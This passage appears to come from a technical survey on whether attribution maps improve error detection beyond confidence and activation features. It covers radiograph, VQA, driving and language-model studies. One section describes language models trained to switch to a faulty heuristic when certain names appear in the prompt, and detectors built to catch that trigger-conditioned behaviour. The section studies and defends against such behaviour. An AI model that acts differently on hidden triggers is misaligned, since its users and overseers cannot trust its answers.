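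If the scores come from probes, the fusion model can fail when it is fitted on the same examples as the probes. A probe with hundreds of weights can appear to make no errors on those examples, so the fusion model would rely almost entirely on that probe and then fail on new images. The remedy is to fit the probe on four fifths of the calibration set, score the remaining fifth with it, and repeat with a different fifth each time until every example has a score from a probe that did not train on it. The fusion model is then fitted on these scores.

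The maximum softmax probability or the decision margin should be a third input. Otherwise $\beta_2$ may be large only because the attribution score duplicates the margin.

Fusion also discards detail before combining the features. For example, an unusual activation in the foliage unit might signal an error only when the attribution also falls on the foliage, but two overall scores can't represent this condition. Adding the product $s_h s_a$ as an input lets each score change the other's effect, but it doesn't restore the connection between particular units and regions.

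### Boosted trees over mixed summaries

Boosted trees can learn such conditions without anyone specifying them. Their inputs are usually a short list of summaries, such as the decision margin, the distance to the class mean, the agreement among neighbours and the entropy of the attribution map. A decision tree splits the images using yes-or-no questions about these values and gives each final group, or leaf, a number. For example, one leaf might contain images with neighbour agreement below 0.5 and attribution entropy above 1.2.

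Boosting adds small trees one at a time:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\,T_m(x), \qquad \hat c_m(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F_m(x)}}$$

Each new tree $T_m$ is trained to predict the error left by the previous trees. If the current confidence is 0.9, the target is +0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. The constant $\eta$, often 0.1 or less, limits the effect of each tree. Training stops when results on a held-out part of the calibration set stop improving.

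Trees don't need standardised features, because their questions depend only on the order of the values. This makes it easy to mix probabilities, distances and attribution shares. (A later section describes a boosted-tree verifier for a language model's reasoning steps.)

The flexibility of tree ensembles is a risk when errors are few. A tree three splits deep has up to eight leaves, so 62 errors leave fewer than eight per leaf on average, and hundreds of such trees can fit noise in the sample. Trees also can't extrapolate. If the largest distance in the calibration set is 40, a new image with a distance of 400 gets the same score as one with 40, all else being equal, even though it is far more unusual. A logistic model's confidence would keep falling as the distance grew.

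Software for boosted trees often reports an importance score for each feature, based on how much splitting on that feature improved the fit. These scores have the same weakness as fitted weights. If an attribution feature closely follows the decision margin, the trees may split on either one, and the attribution can appear important even if removing it would leave the detector's performance unchanged.

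## Does adding attribution help in image classifiers?

In the clearest test on images, a chest radiograph study, Chapagai and colleagues ran the same error detector with and without an attribution feature.

### Three sites and one summary of each map

They trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on NIH ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. They tested both networks on other patients from NIH and on two outside collections, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital and VinDr-CXR from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network assessed each radiograph for up to 12 findings, with one decision per finding, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

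A flag is a decision in which the network reports a finding. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so there were plenty of errors to learn from.

The study reduces each attribution map to its anatomical enrichment. If $L(u)$ is the attribution at pixel $u$, $R$ the chest region and $\Omega$ the whole image, enrichment is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u\in R} L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega} L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

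Enrichment is the chest's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image. If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. A segmentation program outlines the lungs and heart, and the researchers draw a slightly enlarged convex shape around them to mark the chest region.

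They specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

- Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct flags.
- Adding enrichment to the network's confidence improves error detection at new hospitals.

The maps did change between hospitals. For DenseNet-121, enrichment fell for five of six findings at CheXpert and four of ten at VinDr-CXR, and rose significantly for none. For ViT-B/16, it fell for some findings and rose for others. An operator could therefore use a change in average enrichment to detect that the incoming images are different, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

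### Adding enrichment to confidence

The baseline detector is a logistic model that takes the decision margin and the gap between the network's probabilities for the radiograph and its mirror image. A second model adds enrichment, computed with Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues fitted both models on roughly 10,000 NIH flags per network, then tested them on the remaining NIH patients and at the other sites without refitting. The table gives the failure AUROC for flags, with 95% intervals for the change.

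| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Baseline detector | With enrichment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| DenseNet-121, VinDr-CXR | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
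| ViT-B/16, CheXpert | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
| ViT-B/16, VinDr-CXR | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

Enrichment alone was close to chance except with DenseNet-121 on VinDr-CXR, and it always did worse than the margin. No interval extends above 0.0104, so Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the data exclude a gain above 0.011. Even a gain that large would matter little, because by Traub and colleagues' AUGRC formula, with about half the flags correct, it would prevent fewer than three silent failures per 1,000 flags, averaged over acceptance levels.

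On VinDr-CXR, adding enrichment made the detector for DenseNet-121 clearly worse, raising its AURC from 0.415 to 0.427. But the margin alone had a higher failure AUROC there than either combination, so adding the mirror-image gap had already made the detector somewhat worse. The gap was slightly informative on NIH (0.549) and uninformative on VinDr-CXR (0.489). Confidence features can also transfer badly between hospitals, which makes the margin's steadiness more impressive.

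The difference is clearer when an operator keeps only half of the flags. On VinDr-CXR, 57% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50%. On NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 64% to 65%.

### Why the weight changed sign

In the logistic model for DenseNet-121 fitted on the NIH data, enrichment had a standardised weight of −0.071. All else being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in enrichment would lower a confidence of 0.50 to about 0.48. When the researchers refitted the model on VinDr-CXR's own labels, the weight was +0.348, which would raise 0.50 to about 0.59. The detector fitted on NIH therefore slightly lowered its confidence when a map was more concentrated, though on VinDr-CXR it should have raised it.

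Correcting the sign did not help much. The refitted detector's failure AUROC rose by 0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024. Across both networks and all sites, refitting produced no clear gain for flags.

Chapagai and colleagues think the reversal comes largely from the mix of findings. At NIH, DenseNet-121's median enrichment was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.44 for flags of infiltration, a hazy area in the lung.

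| Hospital | Correct flags of an enlarged heart | Correct flags of infiltration | Failure AUROC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 0.45 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

In this invented example, enrichment does not help predict errors within either finding. It only shows which finding the network reported, and that finding is more reliable at one hospital than at the other.

The real results fit this explanation. The median failure AUROC of enrichment within single findings was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 at VinDr-CXR. Among combinations of finding and site with at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags, enrichment was better than chance in 3 of 20 for DenseNet-121 and none of 23 for ViT-B/16, while the margin was better than chance in 14 and 18. A separate rule for each finding would prevent the reversal, but it would have little information to use.

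The attribution method doesn't explain the reversal. On smaller samples of DenseNet-121's flags, enrichment computed with LIME rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 at VinDr-CXR, and with SHAP from 0.454 to 0.556. Label quality may have contributed. The labels at the two outside sites come from agreement among several radiologists, but a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings that the labels omit. The network would have been right about those findings, so their maps would look like those of correct flags.

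### A gain for missed findings

Enrichment was more useful when the network predicted no finding, because missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives. For DenseNet-121, its failure AUROC was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at CheXpert and 0.221 at VinDr-CXR, which become 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779 when the score is reversed. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these missed findings as near misses, in which the network detected evidence in the chest but not enough to cross its threshold. The margin also measures how close the network came to its threshold. Its failure AUROC was higher than that of reversed enrichment at NIH (0.830) and VinDr-CXR (0.842), and almost the same at CheXpert (0.697).

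With weights from NIH, adding enrichment gained at most 0.002 for DenseNet-121 and 0.008 for ViT-B/16. Refitting at each site produced larger gains:

- DenseNet-121 at CheXpert: +0.030 (0.020 to 0.041)
- ViT-B/16 at CheXpert: +0.052 (0.028 to 0.078)
- DenseNet-121 at VinDr-CXR: +0.024 (0.018 to 0.029)

These results are the study's best evidence that an attribution feature can improve on confidence alone, but they are exploratory because the researchers added the refitting after their planned analysis. The gains also depended on local labels. DenseNet-121's weight for enrichment was −0.50 at CheXpert and −0.71 at VinDr-CXR, but −0.01 at NIH.

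Part of the gain at CheXpert may come from a weakened baseline, because the thresholds chosen at NIH worked badly there. DenseNet-121 detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH and under 1% at CheXpert, although it still ranked them well. Margins measured from badly placed thresholds are less comparable between findings. For missed findings, the failure AUROC of ViT-B/16's margin fell from 0.817 at NIH to 0.585 at CheXpert, and enrichment also helped most for missed findings at CheXpert. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels to correct the thresholds and confidence scores instead. Enrichment might add less if the thresholds were corrected, but they did not test this. The gain at VinDr-CXR is harder to explain this way because the margin was strong there, at 0.842.

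### What the radiograph study leaves open

Enrichment can detect a suspicious map only when the attribution lies outside the chest, which was rare for DenseNet-121. Its median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at every site, and fewer than 3% of flags had a value below 1. A wrong flag is usually based on strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

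The chest region also includes both lungs and the heart, so a map centred on the wrong lung can have the same enrichment as one centred on the disease. Maps are often centred in the wrong place. On a CheXpert benchmark of findings that were present, the peak of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the area outlined by radiologists in 58% of cases. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, 89% of their points fell inside the outlined area. Measuring enrichment in a region specific to each finding might give a better feature, and so might measuring disagreement between attribution methods, which was large. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test either as an error detector.

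Another weakness of the ViT-B/16 test is that its combined detector used Grad-CAM, which the researchers consider a poor method for this network. They prefer LIME and SHAP, but these took too much computation to run on more than 500 radiographs per site. When tested alone, enrichment from LIME and SHAP had a failure AUROC between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

The baseline includes confidence but no activations, so the study can't show how attribution compares with an activation probe. Such a probe would have been easy to fit, since the researchers had already trained two simple models on DenseNet-121's 1,024 pooled activations, though to predict the findings rather than the network's errors. A feature that doesn't improve error prediction beyond confidence seems unlikely to add much once a detector also has activations. Enrichment could still help if it predicts errors only in combination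 with particular activation patterns, a relationship that a logistic model with three inputs can't represent.

Ademola and Bodhani (2026) had a similar result in an earlier study of a single chest radiograph dataset. They combined confidence with explanation quality to decide which cases to refer to a person and, according to Chapagai and colleagues, reported marginal gains.

### Maps in place of image features

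*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a more favourable result for attribution. The base classifier receives a photograph and a question, such as "What room is this?", and chooses one of 1,000 answers. The researchers trained small networks to predict whether the classifier's answer was right. The table compares the accuracy of these networks with that of simpler rules.

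| Information used to predict errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the answer is right) | 58.3% |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 60% |
| Five largest probabilities | 61.4% |
| Question and image features | 65% |
| Question and Grad-CAM map | 73.1% |
| All 1,000 probabilities | 81% |

Replacing the image features with the Grad-CAM map improved the predictor's score by eight points. This doesn't show how much the map would add to a predictor that kept the image features.

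The comparison also favours the map because it depends on the question and the classifier's chosen answer as well as the photograph. The image features, which are activations of the image network VGG-19, depend only on the photograph. The map's advantage could therefore come from indirect information about the chosen answer, which the full list of probabilities provides more directly. The result for the list suggests that this information is valuable. The classifier strongly favours certain answers, such as "white" for questions about colour, and a predictor that can identify the favoured answer can learn when it tends to be wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test whether adding the map to the probabilities improves the predictions.

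They report the automatic predictors only as a comparison for human performance. In their main experiment, people predicted the classifier's errors on seven common questions. Those who had not practised were right 63% of the time, and those who received feedback on 50 examples did 13 percentage points better. Showing people Grad-CAM maps, attention maps or the classifier's confidence made no statistically significant difference. A small network could evidently use information in the maps that people could not.

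### The size of a formal explanation

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain a classifier's answer by finding a set of pixels that provably guarantees it. If these pixels stay fixed, the answer stays the same even when every other pixel changes by up to a given amount. No pixel can be removed from the set without losing this guarantee, although a different, smaller set might exist. Their program uses a verification tool to check which pixels can be left out, starting with those that seem least important.

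The feature is the number of pixels in the set. For a small digit classifier on MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, the average was 177 for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. These averages exclude images whose answer could not change even with every pixel free to vary (4% of the correct answers and 0.3% of the wrong ones).

Wu and colleagues took 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from MNIST and another 1,000 answers from GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. They describe explanation size as competitive with the maximum softmax probability at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used both features identified errors with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, where guessing would give 50%. But they did not report the classifier's accuracy with the maximum softmax probability alone, so we don't know how much explanation size added.

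Explanation size and margin probably overlap, because the program has to hold more pixels fixed when an answer has a small margin. Explanation size may still be the better predictor, since it depends on how the classifier would respond to altered images.

Computation time is a serious obstacle. With the fastest settings, an explanation took 28 seconds on average for the small MNIST network, which has two hidden layers of ten units each. It took about four minutes for a small convolutional network on GTSRB and six on CIFAR-10. The approach would need to be far faster to work on a model like ViT-B/16.

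### Monitors for self-driving cars

Researchers in autonomous driving have used attribution maps to predict failures since at least 2019. Many of the driving networks output a steering angle instead of a class, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict the steering error from either the camera image or an attribution map. The map again replaced the image instead of being added to it. They counted an error above five degrees as a failure. On gentle turns, the map version detected 42% of failures and the image version 18%. On medium turns, they detected 56% and 51%, and on sharp turns both detected 68%. The researchers call the results preliminary and give no false-alarm rates, so the map version may have detected more failures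 simply by predicting large errors more often.

The maps may not be attributions in the sense used here either. VisualBackProp, which produces them, averages the activations in each layer, enlarges the result and multiplies it by the average from the layer before. As Mohseni and colleagues describe it, this calculation does not use the gradient of the steering angle. Their result may therefore show the benefit of a good summary of activations.

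*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that does use gradients. It computes a SmoothGrad map of the steering angle for each camera frame. The paper calls these attention maps, but they are unrelated to the attention weights in language models. One version of the monitor scores the change in the map's average brightness from one frame to the next, assuming that the map changes more when the network is unsure. Another trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on maps from normal driving and uses the reconstruction error as the score. Neither version needs examples of failures, because the alarm threshold comes from normal drives.

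Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 349 failures in a driving simulator. They compared it with SelfOracle, which does the same kind of reconstruction on the camera images. The brightness-change version of ThirdEye predicted 99% of failures and SelfOracle 86%, averaged over warning times of one to three seconds. ThirdEye's alarms were correct 44% of the time, compared with 31% for SelfOracle.

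Two thirds of the failures came from steering networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged and run in ordinary sunny weather. A monitor that reads only the camera images, as SelfOracle does, has little chance of detecting a faulty network. SelfOracle predicted 74% of these failures, while ThirdEye predicted all of them. But the researchers set ThirdEye's threshold using drives by the undamaged network. A damaged network may produce different gradients throughout a drive, so some alarms may only reflect that the network had changed.

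The experiment gives good reason to monitor the network as well as its input, but it did not compare ThirdEye with an activation-based method. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares ThirdEye with methods that estimate the network's uncertainty more directly, and describes ThirdEye's scores as "only a proxy of the true uncertainty".

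In object detection, processing a network's activations can make its errors easier to predict. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict which frames a network that locates vehicles and people in road scenes would handle badly, using that network's activations. Before training, they set all activations below a chosen percentile to zero and either kept the rest, rescaled them or replaced them with a constant. They report that this processing reduced the share of missed errors by 14% and improved overall detection by 3% on one large driving dataset. The method uses no attribution, so an attribution map that outperforms raw activations may do so because it simplifies them in a similar way. A fair comparison would prepare the activation-only detector's inputs with the same care.

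## Does adding attribution help in language models?

In the radiograph study, Chapagai and colleagues added attribution to a detector that used only confidence features. Two studies of language models have fitted detectors on activations and attributions together. Neither reported an improvement, though both have weaknesses that could have hidden one. Other researchers have turned attributions into graphs, and a detector fitted on such graphs did far better than activation probes at finding wrong reasoning steps.

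### Treating a language model as a classifier

A language model picks each token by computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applying softmax, so writing one token is classification with a very large number of classes. Most of these choices have no single right answer, because many words could come next. Researchers therefore narrow the task until each output has an error label:

- For a yes/no question, only two tokens matter. The decision margin is the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No".
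- For a factual question, the model writes freely, and a program or another model compares the finished text with a reference answer.
- For a problem that needs several steps, the model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought), and each step has its own label.

For a yes/no question, the obvious attribution target is the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. A written answer has many tokens, each with its own activations and logits, so the researcher must decide which token to explain.

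### Alice, Bob and the faulty heuristic

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty heuristic when it contains one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The heuristic gives the right answer for only some questions.

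Suppose Bob checks a sum by looking only at the last digit. The model should answer "No" for Alice and "Yes" for Bob when asked whether 17 + 25 = 52, because the true sum, 42, also ends in 2. It should answer "No" for both when asked whether 17 + 25 = 43.

The detector has to distinguish Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones, so it should flag Bob's answers even when they are correct. This differs from error detection, where the label depends only on whether the answer is wrong.

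Johnston and colleagues fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. The detectors received no examples of the heuristic. In an earlier version of the datasets, every prompt used either "Alice" or "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by detecting the name in the activations. With more names, an activation-based detector did the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition.

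The activation features are the activation values at a given layer. The attribution features come from attribution patching, which estimates how much the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if each attention head's activation were individually replaced with its average. A third set concatenates the two.

Two scores then measure how unusual a test example is. One is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the fitting examples. The other, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the example's surroundings are with those of its $k$ nearest neighbours:

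$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(x_i)}{\rho(x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the local density, roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. If the new example lies about 3 units from its nearest neighbours, and they lie about 1 unit from their own, its score is about 3. An ordinary example scores about 1. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score works when normal examples form several separate clusters.

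The table gives the AUROC for separating Bob-like from Alice-like prompts with the local outlier factor, after combining the scores from different layers.

| Dataset | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
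| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |

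Attribution has a slightly higher average on Mistral, but that average includes squaring, which has no activation result. On the nine datasets with both results, activations average 0.846 and attributions 0.837. Without modular addition, where Mistral failed to learn the two behaviours, the averages are 0.827 for activations and 0.831 for attributions. The differences are small, and which method scores higher depends on the datasets included.

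With the Mahalanobis distance, attribution again scored slightly higher on Mistral (0.827 against 0.816) but clearly lower on Llama (0.639 against 0.741). Some of Llama's low values are unsurprising, because it didn't learn to behave differently for Alice and Bob on three of the datasets (hemispheres, science questions and sentence implication), so there was little for a detector to find.

Attribution's best result is on sentence implication with Mistral, where it scored 0.957 while activations were at chance. The activations still contained part of the signal, since another score, which also used unlabelled test examples to find directions of unusual variation, reached 0.814 from activations alone. The local outlier factor missed information that a different calculation could use, as we would expect from the distinction between mutual and usable information.

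### What happened when the two were joined

Johnston and colleagues found that datasets that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others, but less consistently when one detector used activations and the other used attributions. The correlation was 0.60 between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions, compared with 0.97 between two activation-based detectors with different scores. They also found that attributions sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not, and that the reverse was much less common.

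This seems promising for a combined detector, but each point in the correlation is a detector's performance on one dataset at one layer. The correlation therefore shows that the two kinds of detector tend to do well on the same datasets, with exceptions. A combined detector would need them to make different mistakes within a dataset, and the correlation doesn't show whether they do.

The researchers report that naively combining the two kinds of feature did not improve performance. However, neither the table they cite nor the appendix tables for individual datasets include a row for the combined detector. We therefore can't tell whether it matched the better of the two, fell between them or did worse than both.

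Joining activations and attributions into one list may also have made a gain unlikely. Each layer of these models has 4,096 activations and 32 attention heads, so with one attribution per head, attributions would make up less than 1% of the list. They could then have almost no effect on a distance computed over the whole list. Computing a separate score from each kind of feature and combining the two scores would avoid this.

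The study also separates questions on which Alice and Bob should give the same answer, where Bob is right, from those on which they should differ, where Bob is wrong. On Mistral, the activation-based local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 on the first group and 0.807 on the second, so it was slightly better at flagging correct answers reached by the faulty heuristic than wrong ones. The attribution-based version scored 0.844 and 0.840. The second group is the most relevant to error detection, and there attribution was ahead by 0.033 on Mistral but behind by 0.050 on Llama. The study doesn't report how well the decision margin alone would have done.

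### Hallucinations in factual answers

In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) tested attribution on actual errors. They asked six language models about capitals, company founders, birthplaces and general trivia, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not contain the reference answer. This rule matched the majority judgment of three people on 98 of 100 checked answers. The models were right between 6% and 67% of the time.

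The idea of using attribution came from machine translation, where the source sentence contributes little to a hallucinated translation. For question answering, Snyder and colleagues expected attribution to be concentrated on a few important words when the answer is correct and spread over the whole question when it is hallucinated. Two examples from Falcon 40B fit this. Attribution was concentrated on "town" and "island" when the model correctly placed the town of Sliema on Malta, but was spread widely when it wrongly named Robert the Bruce as the guardian of Scotland appointed in 1297.

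The pattern did not hold in general. Hallucinations had slightly higher attribution entropy on the trivia questions but lower entropy on the other three topics.

The researchers then trained four separate detectors, using features taken as the model writes its first token. The attribution detector received one integrated-gradients value per question token. The other three received, respectively, the softmax probabilities, the last layer's attention scores and its fully connected activations (the outputs of the part of a layer that processes each token separately). The table summarises 30 results per detector, from six models, each tested on four sets of questions and on all four together. The averages are calculated from the individual results.

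| Features | Lowest AUROC | Average | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Attention scores | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Fully connected activations | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Attribution was useless on average, but there are three reasons to doubt that the test was fair. The most serious is that the attributions explained only the first token of the answer, which was a line break about 96% of the time. They therefore mostly measured which words in the question led the model to start a new line, rather than which words led it to answer "Malta". This hurts attribution much more than activations, because activations at the same position can still contain information about the coming answer. However, Snyder and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that averaged features over all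 the tokens in the answer.

Another weakness is that the researchers discarded the sign of the attributions. Integrated gradients gives each token a list of values, one for each number that represents the token. The researchers reduced each list to its length as a vector, which is never negative, so a word that counted strongly against the chosen token looks the same as one that counted strongly for it.

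The low AUROC values are also suspicious. A detector trained on uninformative features should score close to 0.5, because each test set contains well over a thousand randomly chosen questions, but the attribution detector scored 0.34 and 0.35 on capitals with two of the models. Something may have gone wrong in training this detector, which was a four-layer recurrent network (a design that reads a sequence one item at a time), while the other three were simple networks with one hidden layer.

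Snyder and colleagues also trained one detector on all four kinds of features and found no improvement. For the three larger models, its average AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for fully connected activations alone. The combined detector's inputs included those activations, so it could have matched the activation-only detector by using only them. The drop must therefore come from the difficulty of fitting the detector, not from a lack of information. The researchers suggest the same explanation, citing the larger number of inputs and the mixture of two network designs. The experiment adds attribution, softmax probabilities and attention at once, so even a gain would not have shown which of them helped.

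Attribution was the only one of the four that needed extra computation, with 50 integration steps per answer. The later detector in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) doesn't use attribution. It computes its internal features in one forward pass, and two of them, which measure how the answer's attention is distributed over a source document, account for more than 88% of its feature importance. Importance scores aren't a reliable measure of what a feature adds, but attention weights take much less computation than attributions.

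### Transcoders and attribution graphs

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for attribution in a language model. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), the method it introduces, predicts whether a single step in a chain of thought is wrong. CRV summarises how internal features contributed to one another and to the output, so it uses far more information than a list of contributions to one logit.

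The features come from transcoders. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Its individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a second network trained to produce the same output from the same input, but through a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given token:

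$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{out}}f(x) + b_{\text{out}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 131,072 features and $k = 128$. Because so few features are active at once, a single feature often has a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.

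The nodes of an attribution graph are input tokens, active transcoder features and the most likely next tokens. An edge from one node to another measures how much the first contributed to the second. To compute the edges, the program fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the given input. The computation between features is then linear, so each contribution is an activation multiplied by a fixed weight, as in gradient × activation.

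CRV builds a graph at the last token of each reasoning step and keeps the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It then reduces the graph to three families of numbers:

- Global statistics, which include the number of active features, the probability of the likeliest next token and the entropy of the output probabilities.
- Node statistics, which include the average, maximum and spread of the features' activations, their average influence on the output and how many are active in each layer.
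- Topological statistics, which include the number and strength of edges, how densely they connect the nodes, whether a few nodes act as hubs and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

Boosted trees predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

### Results on reasoning steps

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean (true/false) expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. A larger language model labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, the researchers kept a label only if a program that checked the calculation agreed. They also discarded every step after the first wrong one, because a later step can be a correct calculation from a wrong number.

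The table gives AUROC × 100. The two activation probes read the average hidden state over the tokens of a step.

| Detector | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.81 | 61.87 | 54.91 |
| Energy score | 51.08 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| Logistic probe on activations | 52.91 | 54.22 | 55.86 |
| Two-layer probe on activations | 53.63 | 54.41 | 56.02 |
| CRV with boosted trees | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
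| CRV with a logistic model | 76.4 | 89.5 | 73.8 |

CRV beat every baseline on all three tasks. On arithmetic, it scored 92.47, against 76.45 for the best baseline and about 54 for the activation probes. In the last row, a logistic model on the graph features did almost as well as boosted trees on arithmetic and better on the other two tasks, so the flexibility of the trees doesn't explain CRV's advantage over the probes. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of the input by design, using the same logistic classifier on either statistics of the attention weights or hidden states.

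A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. About 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. To catch 95% of these errors, CRV also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. In a test set of roughly 31,000 steps, that would be about 11,400 false alarms for some 350 errors. The best baseline would have flagged 63% of the correct steps. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, or about 50 in the test set, so those results are much less certain than the arithmetic ones.

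### Whether the gain comes from attribution

Zhao and colleagues' activation probes were surprisingly weak. By comparison, Ghasemabadi and Niu's probe on a single token's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.86 on competition maths, although it judged whole answers from a different model. Zhao and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the layer for their probes, and ended up with layer 0 for both Boolean expressions and GSM8K. At layer 0, the network has only looked up a fixed list of numbers for each token. An average over this layer reflects which tokens a step contains, but not how the network computed the step.

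Layer 0 may have been chosen because the deeper layers contained little that these probes could use. It may also have been chosen by chance, since the whole Boolean dataset has only about 250 errors and a small validation set would contain very few of them. In either case, the probes read one layer at a time, while CRV's graph draws on every layer and on the earlier text, so CRV may have an advantage just because the probes' averaging discards information.

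CRV's features also aren't purely attributions. The node statistics mix activations with influence scores, and the global statistics include two ordinary measures of confidence. Zhao and colleagues removed one family at a time on the arithmetic task:

| Features | AUROC × 100 | Correct steps flagged to catch 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
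| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 39.19% |

Removing the topological statistics, the family that depends most on the graph's edges, reduced performance the least. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the state of important individual features is a stronger signal than the graph's overall structure. This suggests that transcoder activations alone might reach much of CRV's performance, but they did not test a detector that used the activation statistics without the influence scores. One family can also make up for the loss of another, so a small drop doesn't prove that topology contains little information.

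*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses the same mixture, applying attribution graphs to individual lines of code written by a language model. Its features include graph statistics, the probability of the top token, and the entropy of the output.

The number of active features probably depends mostly on the length of the text up to that step, because each token can add up to 4,096 active features (128 in each of 32 layers). Length could predict errors, because Llama's final answers were right 95% of the time for arithmetic expressions with three operators and 53% with ten. CRV's advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, so the number of operators can't explain all of it. A step's position within the solution could still explain part of it.

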